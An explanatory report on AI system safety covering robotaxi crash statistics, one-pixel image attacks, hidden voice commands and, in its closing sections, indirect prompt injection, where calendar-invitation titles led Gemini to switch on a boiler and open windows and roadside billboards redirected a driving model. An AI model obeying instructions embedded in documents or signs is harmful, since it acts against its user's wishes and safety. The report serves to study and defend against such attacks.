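The table compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers. Its intervals come from a Poisson calculation based on Waymo's crash counts and treat the human rate as exact.

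| Outcome | Study | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash | Teoh and colleagues | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% | 60–75% |
| Crash with non-fatal injury | Teoh and colleagues | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% | 68–89% |
| Crash with any injury | Waymo | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Waymo | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
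| Serious injury or death | Waymo | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |

The 95% reduction is the least precise of Waymo's three results because it is based on three crashes. The true reduction could plausibly be 85%, which would still be very large.

Results for single cities are less certain. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human one, but it was based on only two crashes. Small samples can also make Waymo look safer than it is. In its June update, the company reported no serious crashes in Atlanta, where it would have expected about 1.2 from human drivers. Drivers of exactly average ability would also have no serious crashes over that distance about 30% of the time.

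Insurance claims provide a separate check. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern safety features, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars explains little of the gap.

### What researchers dispute

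Independent researchers mostly question the size of Waymo's advantage, and whether average human driving is the right standard.

Many robotaxis crash with nobody inside, so there are fewer people to hurt. In Teoh's sample, 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang found that 66% of crashes with human drivers injured someone, compared with 28% of crashes with driverless cars and 44% of those with driverless cars carrying passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the difference between human drivers and driverless cars. This adjustment is rough too, because occupied robotaxis may travel at other times and on other routes than empty ones.

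Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags go off whether or not anybody is aboard. Its reduction in airbag crashes is as large as its reduction in injury crashes. It also reports 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and an empty car can hit a pedestrian as easily as an occupied one. Empty cars probably make the reduction in injuries look somewhat larger than it is, but they can't explain most of it.

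The choice of human benchmark matters at least as much. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS use 1.27. Waymo weights its figure towards the districts where its cars drive and adds an allowance for crashes that people don't report. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area and account for under-reporting by excluding minor Waymo crashes. Compared with Waymo crash rates calculated to match each benchmark, the two methods give reductions in injury crashes of 90% and 76% respectively. Confidence intervals don't include this disagreement because they measure only random variation.

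Waymo's benchmark also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Waymo found that human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., but the mileage data behind the benchmark are annual averages. If robotaxis do more of their driving at night than private cars do, the published comparison understates their advantage.

Critics quoted by Quartz (2026) want more independent evaluations, since much of the data comes from the company. The IIHS study only partly meets that demand, because it had to rely on crash narratives that the operators wrote. Jang used a language model to read the same kind of narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle, but the model recognised this in only seven.

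Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that the human standard is far too low. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and Teoh and his co-authors accept that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Sober, attentive drivers would be a more demanding comparison, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers drive.

### Tesla and the companies that publish no mileage

These findings can't be applied to other companies because, according to IIHS, only Waymo publishes the driverless mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Teoh's team judged 35% of Cruise's reported crashes serious enough to be police-reportable, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but without Cruise's mileage, nobody can calculate how often its cars crashed.

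Tesla publishes crash rates for its driver-assistance systems, which measure a person and a machine working together. Its safety report for the first quarter of 2025 gave one crash per 7.44 million miles with Autopilot in use, compared with a US average of one per 702,000 miles. But people use Autopilot mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer per mile, while the US average covers every kind of road and cars of every age. Tesla also counts only crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it noted that airbags deploy in only about 18% of police-reported crashes. Comparing airbag crashes in Teslas with all police-reported crashes would therefore make Teslas look more than five times safer even if they crashed just as often as other cars.

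Critics using federal data have estimated that Tesla's robotaxis crash more often than human drivers. In February 2026 Lambert, the journalist who traced fatal crashes through Tesla's redacted reports, counted 14 reported crashes in Austin and estimated that the cars had driven about 800,000 miles. That is about one crash per 57,000 miles, even though a Tesla employee was usually in the car to monitor it. Tesla estimates that the average American driver has one minor collision per 229,000 miles.

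Lambert's comparison has weaknesses too. The mileage is an extrapolation, and 14 crashes are compatible with a crash rate anywhere from one per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000. Tesla must also report scrapes that a private driver might not report. The calculation doesn't establish that the robotaxis are less safe than human drivers, but Tesla hasn't published the data needed to show that they are safer.

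### Injuries, deaths and broken rules

There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have a better injury record than the average human driver on the city streets where they operate. Waymo's own counts, the IIHS study and the insurance claims all show a large difference in Waymo's favor. Nobody outside the other operators can tell how their cars compare with human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is encouraging but thin. The IIHS study recorded no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers in its data were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which works out to only about one over the same distance. At that rate, human drivers would be in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles.

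Waymo doesn't publish deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small. The 3 ÷ *n* formula works only when there have been no fatal crashes, and Waymo cars have been in some. In one, in January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo car, and one person died. Any fatal crashes that fit Waymo's counting rules should be among its three serious ones. At the human rate, chance would produce a count that low about 2% of the time if only one of the three was fatal, and about 15% of the time if all three were. The human rate also includes faster roads than most of those Waymo uses, so the expected six may be too high. Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do, but there isn't yet enough mileage to prove it.

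There isn't enough data to compare how often driverless cars and people break traffic rules without hurting anyone. Crash rates don't include cars that pass a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, and nobody publishes how many stopped buses robotaxis or people encounter. Koopman's rough estimate, that Waymo's cars were perhaps ten times worse than people around school buses, points in the opposite direction from the crash studies. The safety comparisons by Waymo and IIHS cover driving on surface streets, so they leave out Waymo's problem with closed freeway lanes.

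### How a safe average can hide a defect

An overall crash rate is an average over every situation a car meets, weighted by how much each contributes. Suppose that stopped school buses account for one-thousandth of a human driver's crash risk. A robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a person around buses and 80% safer everywhere else. Taking the human risk as 1, its total is

*0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.2 ≈ 0.21*

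The robotaxi is still 79% safer overall, and the difference from 80% is too small to detect in a crash study of any realistic size. But every car in its fleet is ten times as dangerous to children getting off a stopped bus.

A company can therefore be right about its average and a regulator can still be right to order a recall. The average also depends on the mix of driving. If the robotaxi in this example drove ten times as many school routes, its bus risk would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 and its total risk from 0.21 to about 0.3, even if its software stayed the same.

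## How can changing a single pixel change what a network sees?

An image classifier can label nearly all its test pictures correctly and still mislabel an altered copy of one that looks the same to a person. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2013, according to *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023). The result was surprising because such networks were starting to rival people on standard tests. Szegedy's team suggested that the pictures that cause these failures are so rare among all possible pictures that a test set would almost never include one.

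In 2014 Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation, that networks respond to small changes in a roughly linear way. A linear score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, so thousands of tiny changes that push it in the same direction can shift it a lot. Other researchers have stressed that many ordinary pictures lie close to a decision boundary, where the winning label changes. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks also learn faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, so disturbing those patterns changes the answer. These explanations could all be partly right. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, still described the causes as largely unknown.

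### How small is one pixel?

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If *x* is the original picture and *x′* the altered one, there are three common ways to measure the change:

*pixels touched = number of pixels where x′ differs from x*

*largest shift = max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|*

*total size = √ Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²*

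Most research on these attacks limits how far each colour value in a picture can shift. A typical limit is 8/255, which lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between dark and full brightness. A one-pixel attack changes only one pixel, about 0.1% of a picture this size, but can give it any colour.

Turning one black pixel white changes a picture by a Euclidean length of √3, or about 1.73, almost the same as moving all 3,072 values by 8/255, which gives about 1.74. But if all the weights in a linear score were about the same size, the change spread over the whole picture could move the score about 32 times as far as the single pixel could. Adding up many small changes therefore can't explain a one-pixel failure. Either the network responds far more strongly to some pixels than to others, or the picture was already close to a decision boundary.

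### The 2017 experiment

The single-pixel example in Ma and colleagues' introduction goes back to work that Su, Vargas and Sakurai first published in October 2017. *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026) treats that work as the origin of the field. Su, Vargas and Sakurai changed one pixel in each picture and counted the attack as a success if the network then gave any wrong label. They needed to see the network's scores but not its weights.

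The experiments used two well-known image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, while ImageNet has larger photographs and 1,000 classes. The table gives the results, where "confidence" is the average score the network gave its wrong answer.

| Pictures | Network | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Pictures successfully attacked | Confidence |
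|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | All-convolutional | 86.9% | 68.7% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | Network in Network | 87.7% | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10, Kaggle version | VGG16 | 85.5% | 63.5% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10, original | All-convolutional | Not given | 22.6% | 56.6% |
| CIFAR-10, original | Network in Network | Not given | 35.2% | 60.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | VGG16 | Not given | 31.4% | 53.6% |
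| ImageNet | AlexNet | 57.3% | 16.0% | 22.9% |

The usually quoted success rate, about 68%, is the average for the version of CIFAR-10 from Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests. That version has 300,000 test pictures, and some are blurred, rotated or clipped, or already contain a few random bad pixels. The team also included pictures that the networks had already mislabelled. On the original CIFAR-10, they attacked only pictures that the networks had labelled correctly, and the success rate fell by half or more.

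Altering one pixel at a time at random changed the label of 50% of the Kaggle pictures on the all-convolutional network, 42% on Network in Network and 16% on VGG16. The paper gives the number of random tries per picture as 100 in one sentence and 80,000 in another. Some mistakes were also much easier to cause than others. For example, the label of a cat picture readily changed to dog but hardly ever to car.

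The ImageNet result is weaker evidence than the others. The attack succeeded on only about 24 of 150 pictures, so the true success rate against that network could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%. The network, AlexNet, dates from 2012 and mislabels more than two in five pictures even without an attack. Its confidence in the wrong answers was also low, at 22.9%. However, the team searched no harder than before, even though each picture had 50 times as many pixels, so a longer search might have succeeded more often.

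The published results changed as the team revised the paper. The first version reported success on 73.8% of test images, with 98.7% average confidence. A later version gave a success rate of 41% on ImageNet, and the last version gives 16%. The last version also still includes a confidence of 5.53% that appears to belong to the older ImageNet test. Anyone quoting the attack's results should therefore give both the version and the dataset.

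### What happens inside the network

Networks of this kind slide small filters across the picture. With filters of 3 by 3 pixels, each pixel feeds into nine values in the next layer, and those feed into 25 positions in the layer after that. After *n* such layers the pixel can influence

*(2n + 1)²*

positions. Fifteen layers give 961, nearly the whole of a 32 by 32 picture. One pixel can therefore reach almost everything the last layers compute, but how much it matters there depends on the weights along the way.

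Vargas and Su, who had devised the original attack with a third researcher, traced the effect of a single-pixel change through ResNet, a much deeper network. They made 1,000 attempts on CIFAR-10 pictures that the network had labelled correctly, and 318 succeeded. They then compared each layer's output for the original and altered pictures. In a typical success, the difference began as a dot and spread until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map.

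The spread of a pixel change through the network explains how one pixel can alter the label, but it doesn't predict when it will, because some failed attempts spread just as far as successful ones. One failed attempt cut the network's confidence in the right label from 99% to 52%, not quite enough to change the label. Another looked similar inside the network but lowered the confidence by only one percentage point. On average, the 318 successes and 682 failures were hard to tell apart, except that the successes tended to be nearer the centre of the picture.

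When Vargas and Su moved a one-pixel change that had fooled a network to a random place in the picture, it almost always failed, but it worked much more often on one of the eight neighbouring pixels. They concluded that the weakness belongs to a small region of the picture rather than to a single pixel. That fits the idea that networks rely heavily on a few areas, although nobody outside the original team ran this analysis.

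### An altered file is not an altered scene

The experiments show that high test accuracy doesn't guarantee stable behaviour on slightly altered versions of the test pictures. Accuracy is measured on only one version of each picture, but a 32 by 32 pixel picture has about 17 billion one-pixel variants (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours).

The attacker has to set one pixel to an exact value after the camera has recorded the image and before the network reads it, so these results don't establish that anyone can fool a working camera this way. In the 2017 tests, a successful attack on a CIFAR-10 picture also took between 12,400 and 20,000 trial evaluations on average, depending on the network. A car driving past a sign gives an attacker no opportunity to run that many trials. Sensor noise, changing light and image compression would also tend to wipe out a single altered pixel. Altering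 physical objects, such as road signs, is a different attack with its own evidence.

Morshed and colleagues reach a similar view in their review of 32 studies. In their detailed discussion, they call the practical threat limited and note that compressing, resizing or smoothing a picture can remove the effect. They value the attack mainly as a way to probe how fragile a network is. They are less careful in the abstract, where they warn that one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification", which the ImageNet result contradicts.

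The review also shows that the evidence is still narrow. Most of the 32 studies used small pictures and older networks, only four used a wide range of data, and only two supplied complete code. None measured whether vision transformers, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and weighs them against one another, resist one-pixel changes. The patches might weaken the effect of a single pixel. The success rates from 2017 therefore can't be assumed to hold for the networks that companies use now.

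### One yellow pixel on a pathology slide

The attack is more plausible where software reads stored files. *One-Pixel Attack Deceives Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Cancer* (Korpihalkola, Sipola and colleagues, 2020) tested it on an openly available IBM breast cancer detector. The detector takes 64-by-64-pixel squares cut from scans of tissue slides and estimates whether each contains mitosis, or cell division, which helps doctors judge how fast a tumour is growing. The researchers used only squares that the detector had classified correctly and confidently.

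They reported that changing one pixel hid the mitosis in 91% of attacks and created a false one in 84%. Both percentages exclude attempts in which the search stalled at the start, which were 30% of the attempts to hide mitosis and 99.7% of the attempts to create it. Across all attempts, the attack hid mitosis in 3,407 of 5,343 cases (64%) and created a false one in 173 of 80,725 (0.2%).

Changing one pixel could easily make the detector miss signs of cancer, but it was very hard to make it raise a false alarm. A miss is the worse error for a patient because it can delay treatment. But the paper's abstract overstates the result by describing it as reversing a diagnosis. The test flipped the label on one small square, while a whole slide yields a great many, and the team didn't measure how a patient's overall result would change. The altered pixel was also usually pure yellow, which stands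 out against dark tissue if a person looks closely.

An attacker would need access to the hospital's image files, and someone with that access could do damage in simpler ways. The finding may be more useful as a warning about accidents, because a transmission error can also corrupt a pixel. In *One Pixel Can Change the Diagnosis*, Huang, Sahel and colleagues (2025) study both deliberate and accidental changes to the input of a breast ultrasound classifier, and combine them with estimates of the model's uncertainty to find regions where it is fragile. Morshed and colleagues propose that regulators match the test to the use. Systems that analyse uploaded medical images would have to withstand digital tampering, and camera systems would also be tested against attacks carried out in the physical world.

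### Defences and what they cost

The most studied defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the network the correct labels for them. Other defences clean up the image before the network processes it, or try to detect suspicious inputs. New attacks defeated many early defences in the cycle that Ma and colleagues describe, some because they had only hidden the information that attackers relied on.

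Because of that history, researchers now report robustness in two ways. Measured robustness is the share of test pictures that a network still labels correctly under a standard set of strong attacks. A better attack could lower it. Certified robustness is the share for which a mathematical proof shows that no change within the limit can alter the correct label. For the same network and the same limit,

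*certified accuracy ≤ true worst-case accuracy ≤ measured accuracy*

One kind of proof replaces each pixel value with the range it could take and works out the range of every score. If the lowest possible score for the right label is above the highest possible score for any other, the picture is safe. Another kind adds random noise to many copies of the picture and lets the network vote. If the winning label gets a share *p* of the votes, the standard result guarantees it against any change up to a total size of

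*radius = noise level × Φ⁻¹(p)*

where Φ⁻¹ converts the share into standard deviations on a bell curve. With a noise level of 0.5, a label needs about 93% of the votes for a guaranteed radius of 0.75. Because the votes are a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

The measured scores in the table are the best in RobustBench, a public catalogue of defended networks, as compiled in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). The catalogue's newest network dates from 2024, so stronger networks may exist elsewhere. The certified scores come from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) where the largest shift is limited, and from *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) where the total size is limited. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

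| Pictures | Permitted change | Kind of score | Accuracy under attack | Same method, unaltered pictures | Best undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Largest shift 8/255 | Measured | 75.3% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size 0.5 | Measured | 87.3% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Largest shift 8/255 | Measured | 44.8% | 75.1% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | Largest shift 4/255 | Measured | 62.1% | 78.8% | 91.0% |
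| CIFAR-10 | Largest shift 2/255 | Certified | 65.1% | 79.2% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest shift 8/255 | Certified | 40.4% | 54.8% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Total size 0.75 | Certified | 44.3% | 85.4% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | Total size 1.5 | Certified | 32.7% | 72.3% | 91.0% |

In the two rows for certified total size, the accuracy on unaltered pictures may come from a different noise setting than the certified score. The best certified score is also disputed. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) claims the best CIFAR-10 results for total sizes up to 1.0, but reports that methods using diffusion models, a type of image generator, do better on ImageNet.

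Defending a network against altered pictures makes it less accurate on unaltered ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network gets 6.4% of unaltered pictures wrong, compared with 0.5% for the best undefended one, or about 13 times as many mistakes. That comparison isn't entirely fair, because such networks differ in design and sometimes in training data. When Bunzel compared defended networks with undefended ones of the same or a related design, the average drop in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. About half of these comparisons used a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

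A good score in one row of the table doesn't show that a network resists one-pixel attacks. In the 2017 tests on CIFAR-10 networks, the attacks changed the altered pixel's colour values by an average of 123 to 145 steps, far beyond a limit of 8. A guarantee that covers all changes up to a large enough total size does include one-pixel attacks, because the total change from altering a single pixel can't exceed 1.73. At a radius of 2.0, the noise-based method in the table certifies 12.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures and 24.8% of ImageNet pictures. The method can't rule out successful attacks on the remaining pictures, though they aren't necessarily vulnerable.

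Researchers can also directly prove that a network is safe against a few altered pixels, though published tests so far involve small networks. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) covers up to five altered pixels on small greyscale images of clothing and three on CIFAR-10. Its method was faster than an earlier tool on most images, but both ran out of time on one of the clothing images.

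Poor quality assurance only partly explains adversarial examples, because nobody knows how to remove the weakness. A careful team can measure it, smooth or compress incoming pictures, and protect its image files from tampering, and neglecting those steps would be a failure of quality assurance. But under attack, even the best catalogued network gets a quarter of CIFAR-10 pictures wrong, and CIFAR-10 is one of the easier tests. The most robust network also isn't always the safest choice. A car's vision system processes ordinary scenes all day and may never face a digital attack, so giving up several percentage points of ordinary accuracy to resist one could cause more accidents than it prevents.

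## How can a voice assistant obey a command its owner does not notice?

When a voice assistant receives a command, a microphone turns the sound into an electrical signal, a speech recogniser turns the signal into words, and other software carries out the request. The assistant may also check who is speaking. A hidden command can exploit a fault in the microphone or the recogniser, and either fault is worse if the assistant does not check the speaker.

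Ma and colleagues took their example of hidden commands from a May 2018 New York Times article, which SBS reprinted as *Alexa and Siri can hear this hidden command. You can't*. The article covered commands disguised as noise, pitched above human hearing or buried in music, and described them all as "undetectable to the human ear". That is wrong for the noise, which anyone in the room can hear. Grouping the attacks together also obscures that they exploit different faults, which need different repairs.

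### Noise that a recogniser accepts as speech

A speech recogniser reduces sound to a small set of measurements and ignores the rest, including some of what people rely on to understand speech. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) produced garbled recordings that kept mainly the features the recogniser uses. With background noise present, they played three commands from loudspeakers about 3 m away to a Samsung Galaxy S4 and an iPhone 6, both using Google's recogniser. They also paid people online to write down what they heard.

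| Command | Phones, ordinary version | Phones, garbled version | People, ordinary version | People, garbled version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OK Google" | 90% | 95% | 89% | 22% |
| "Turn on airplane mode" | 75% | 45% | 69% | 24% |
| "Call 911" | 90% | 40% | 87% | 94% |

Overall, the phones recognised 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of the ordinary ones, but they stopped recognising speech beyond 3.5 m. The attack worked best for "OK Google", which only wakes the phone. It failed for "Call 911", which people understood far more often than the phones did, although the researchers had thought the recording was unintelligible. The listeners could replay each clip and earned more for correct answers, so someone at home who heard a command once would probably understand less.

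The team then attacked CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser whose workings they knew in full. Only one of 377 human transcriptions of these commands had the right meaning. Sphinx recognised one of the commands in 82 of 100 attempts, at half a metre in a quiet room. But Sphinx used an older kind of statistical model, so this stronger result isn't evidence about deep neural networks.

These attacks exploit a fault in the recogniser, which accepts sounds that no person would take for speech, so a second program can learn to reject those sounds. The team's detector caught 99.8% of the garbled commands of the kind it was trained on, but only 69% of those made for Sphinx. As with images, a defence that works against known attacks can do much worse against a new one. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* that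 earlier attacks often depended on detailed knowledge of one model and on particular microphones and speakers. They reported attacks that needed neither.

### Ultrasound and laser light

People can't hear sound above about 20 kHz, and phone microphones aren't meant to pick it up. But microphones distort such sound slightly, and *DolphinAttack* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) showed that this distortion can reproduce a spoken command. The recogniser then receives something close to ordinary speech, although nobody in the room hears it.

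"DolphinAttack: Inaudible Voice Commands" reports tests on 16 types of device and seven recognisers, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. The attack succeeded with nearly all of them. Its range was short, from 2 cm to 175 cm depending on the device. An Amazon Echo accepted commands from 165 cm, but the navigation system of an Audi Q3 only from 10 cm. Background noise also affected the success rate. An Apple Watch 20 cm away obeyed "turn on airplane mode" every time in office noise, 80% of the time in café noise and 30% in street noise.

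Other teams' attacks worked from farther away. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) reports 100% success against an Android phone at 3 m and 80% against an Echo at 2 m. Researchers at the University of Illinois sent commands from 25 feet (7.6 m), according to Grainger College of Engineering's *Alexa and Siri Can Hear This Hidden Command. You Can’t* (2018). Their commands could pass through an open window but not a wall.

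The repair should be made in the hardware. Training the recogniser to transcribe speech better would not help, because it already transcribes correctly what the microphone delivers. The iPhone 6 Plus largely resisted the attack: it woke up at 2 cm but never accepted a command. The newer iPhone 7 Plus accepted commands from 18 cm, which suggests that the older phone's parts happened to protect it and were not designed to.

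Software might still detect traces of the distortion. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector that correctly classified all 14 of its test recordings, seven genuine and seven from attacks. That test is too small to rely on, because a detector that misses a third of attacks would still have about a 6% chance of catching all seven.

Sugawara, Genkin and colleagues (2020) found in *Light Commands* that microphones also respond to light. They pointed a laser at a device's microphone and varied the laser's brightness in the pattern of a recorded command. The microphone produced the same kind of signal as it would for sound, and all 17 devices they tested accepted commands this way. They counted an attack as successful at a given distance only if the device recognised every test command three times in a row.

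Researchers used a laser no stronger than a legal laser pointer to control a Google Home speaker and a first-generation Echo Plus from 110 m away, the full length of their corridor. From a bell tower, they also got a Google Home on an office windowsill 75 m away to accept a command through closed double glazing. Phones and tablets needed a stronger laser and responded only from 5 to 20 m.

The attacker needs a clear view of the device and a steady aim, and someone in the room may notice the spot of light or the device's response. A cover that blocks light but lets sound through would prevent the attack. A device could also compare the signals from its microphones, since a voice reaches all of them and a narrow beam reaches only one. The team warned that a wide beam could defeat this comparison, and did not build or test either defence.

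### Commands buried in music and speech

The commands from 2018 are adversarial examples in sound, close relatives of the altered pictures. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, changed recordings so slightly that people would hardly notice, and a neural network called DeepSpeech, in an open-source version from Mozilla, then transcribed whatever phrase the researchers had chosen. They measured each change against the original recording:

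*relative loudness in decibels = 20 × log₁₀(peak of the change ÷ peak of the original)*

For speech, the change averaged −31 decibels relative to the original, so its peak was about 3% as high as the original's. For classical music, the average was −20 decibels, or 10%.

The attack succeeded every time, on 100 recordings with ten target phrases each. But the researchers knew everything about the network and gave it the altered files directly. SBS's reprint illustrates the work with an Amazon Echo that adds something to a shopping list while its owner hears an orchestra, although the experiment didn't test an Echo or play any sound in a room.

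Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *CommanderSong*, played altered songs aloud to Kaldi, an open-source recogniser that uses a neural network. They knew of no commercial assistant built on Kaldi, so they assembled a substitute with an iPhone 6S as its microphone. Kaldi recognised every word of the commands when they supplied the audio files directly, and 60% to 96% of the words when they played the songs from 1.5 m away, depending on the loudspeaker and the command. The share of complete commands recognised over the air may have been lower.

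The songs also had to be changed much more for the commands to work when played through the air. In the songs meant for loudspeakers, the added sound had about two-thirds to three-quarters as much power as the music. About 65% of listeners noticed something abnormal in these songs, though many blamed the speaker or the radio, and none of the 204 participants identified a command.

The songs worked only partly on other recognisers. Software from the Chinese company iFLYTEK recognised "open the door" and "good night" every time, but its phone keyboard never recognised "airplane mode on". DeepSpeech recognised none of the commands. Reducing the audio quality before recognition cut the success rate of the over-the-air songs to 8%, while the recogniser still understood 91% of genuine commands.

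A year later, Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* that such targeted attacks were still easy for people to notice and ineffective when played aloud. They made the attacks imperceptible in audio files supplied directly to the speech recognizer, and made progress in simulated rooms towards attacks that work when played aloud. None of these three studies made a commercial assistant carry out an imperceptible command played through the air.

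The table shows why retraining the recogniser can help with only some of these attacks.

| How the command arrives | What fails | Would retraining the recogniser help? | Other repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled speech | Recogniser | Probably, against known kinds | Separate detector |
| Ultrasound | Microphone | No | Microphone that suppresses ultrasound |
| Laser light | Microphone | No | Light barrier, comparison between microphones |
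| Altered music or speech | Recogniser's learned model | Partly, judging by experience with images | Reduced audio quality before recognition |
| A stranger's ordinary voice | No check on the speaker | No | Voice check, PIN or confirmation |

### No check on who is speaking

Anyone who can talk near the device can try the attack in the last row without special equipment. *Cocaine Noodles*, the paper that began the work on garbled speech, had already pointed out that Siri and Google Now did not distinguish their owners from other people.

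By 2018, makers of voice assistants said they had protections. Amazon and Google told The New York Times that their assistants used voice recognition to block certain commands from unfamiliar voices. Google also said its assistant had features to counter undetectable audio commands. Apple said its HomePod speaker was designed not to unlock doors, and that an iPhone had to be unlocked before Siri would open apps or access sensitive data.

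Sugawara and colleagues tested such protections the following year. Google Home and Alexa speakers would not make purchases for an unrecognised voice, but would unlock a door for one. On phones, Google and Apple checked the voice only for the wake word, such as "Hey Siri", and accepted the rest of the command in any voice. Even the wake-word check was weak, as one of 18 stock computer voices passed as the woman whose voice the device had learned on each of the four phones and tablets in the study.

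Some smart locks required a spoken PIN. The August Smart Lock Pro accepted codes as short as one digit and allowed unlimited wrong guesses, and the researchers opened it with a program that kept guessing. Amazon limited users to three wrong attempts, but Google left the PIN check to the lock makers. Voice-controlled garage doors often required no PIN.

Cars were somewhat better protected. Through an unofficial add-on, voice commands could unlock a Tesla Model S and control its heating without a PIN, but couldn't start it unless the key was nearby. Ford's own service required a PIN for unlocking doors and starting the engine, again with no limit on guesses. The researchers started a Ford's engine, but a check inside the car shut it off as soon as they moved the car out of Park.

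These are failures of quality assurance. Limiting PIN attempts was a well-known precaution that required no advance in machine learning. The maker may not have treated the assistant as safety-critical, because a speaker that plays music can't hurt anyone, but it becomes safety-critical when the owner connects it to a lock, a heater or a car. The researchers informed Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook, August, Ford, Tesla and a microphone supplier before publishing in November 2019, and their results describe the products as they were then.

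### An invitation that turned on the boiler

Newer assistants use large language models, which are networks trained on text and able to follow written instructions. They receive the user's request and the text of emails, web pages or calendar entries as one stream of words. If one of those documents contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though the user had given it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The owner could read the instruction in the document but has no reason to look for it.

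*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) shows that assistants powered by Google's Gemini can obey an instruction placed in the title of a calendar invitation. The researchers sent such invitations, and Gemini read the titles when the user asked about upcoming events. After the user thanked it, Gemini turned on the boiler, opened the windows or switched on the lights, depending on the invitation. The attacker needed only the user's email address. The researchers ran all their tests on their own accounts and recorded them on video.

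Google built a safeguard into Gemini by giving each service, such as the calendar or the home devices, a separate agent that only a coordinating model can start. The calendar agent could not operate the windows itself. But it passed the text of the invitation to the coordinating model, which followed the instruction and started the home agent. The safeguard did not check where the text had come from.

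The paper covers 14 attacks, including deleting appointments, stealing email and streaming video of the user. The researchers rated ten of them as high risk or worse, on a scale adapted from car cybersecurity. Opening a window received the top overall rating because it could let in burglars or violate someone's privacy. None of the attacks received the highest safety rating, which is for outcomes that threaten life.

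The team reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google responded by requiring more user confirmations before sensitive actions, handling web links more strictly and adding classifiers that look for injected instructions. It said that it had tested these defences internally and released them to all users before the paper came out. It also called the techniques "theoretical", although the attacks had opened physical windows.

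Asking the user to confirm a command is probably the most reliable of these defences for a lock or a boiler, because it doesn't depend on recognising every malicious text. It works only if people read what they are approving. Nassi and colleagues estimated that suitable defences could reduce the risks to between very low and medium, but they did not base this estimate on new attacks against the repaired system.

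### Signs that a machine takes as orders

Researchers are now connecting similar models to cameras on drones and vehicles, where the text can be on a sign. *CHAI* (2025) describes signs that misled such models in three tasks: choosing an emergency landing site for a drone, driving, and tracking an object. The highest success rate was 93%.

*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (April 2026) tested a driving model on edited pictures of real streets, with a user instruction to drive ahead. When a roadside billboard read "TURN RIGHT", the model planned a right turn. In another picture, it planned to keep going despite a genuine "Road Closed" sign. A protective layer that checked whether each sign was relevant handled both cases correctly. Because the tests used pictures, they don't establish that a billboard can redirect any car now on the road.

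The model read the billboard correctly but wrongly treated its text as authoritative, whereas altering a road sign causes a network to misread the sign. Better text recognition could even make this problem worse.

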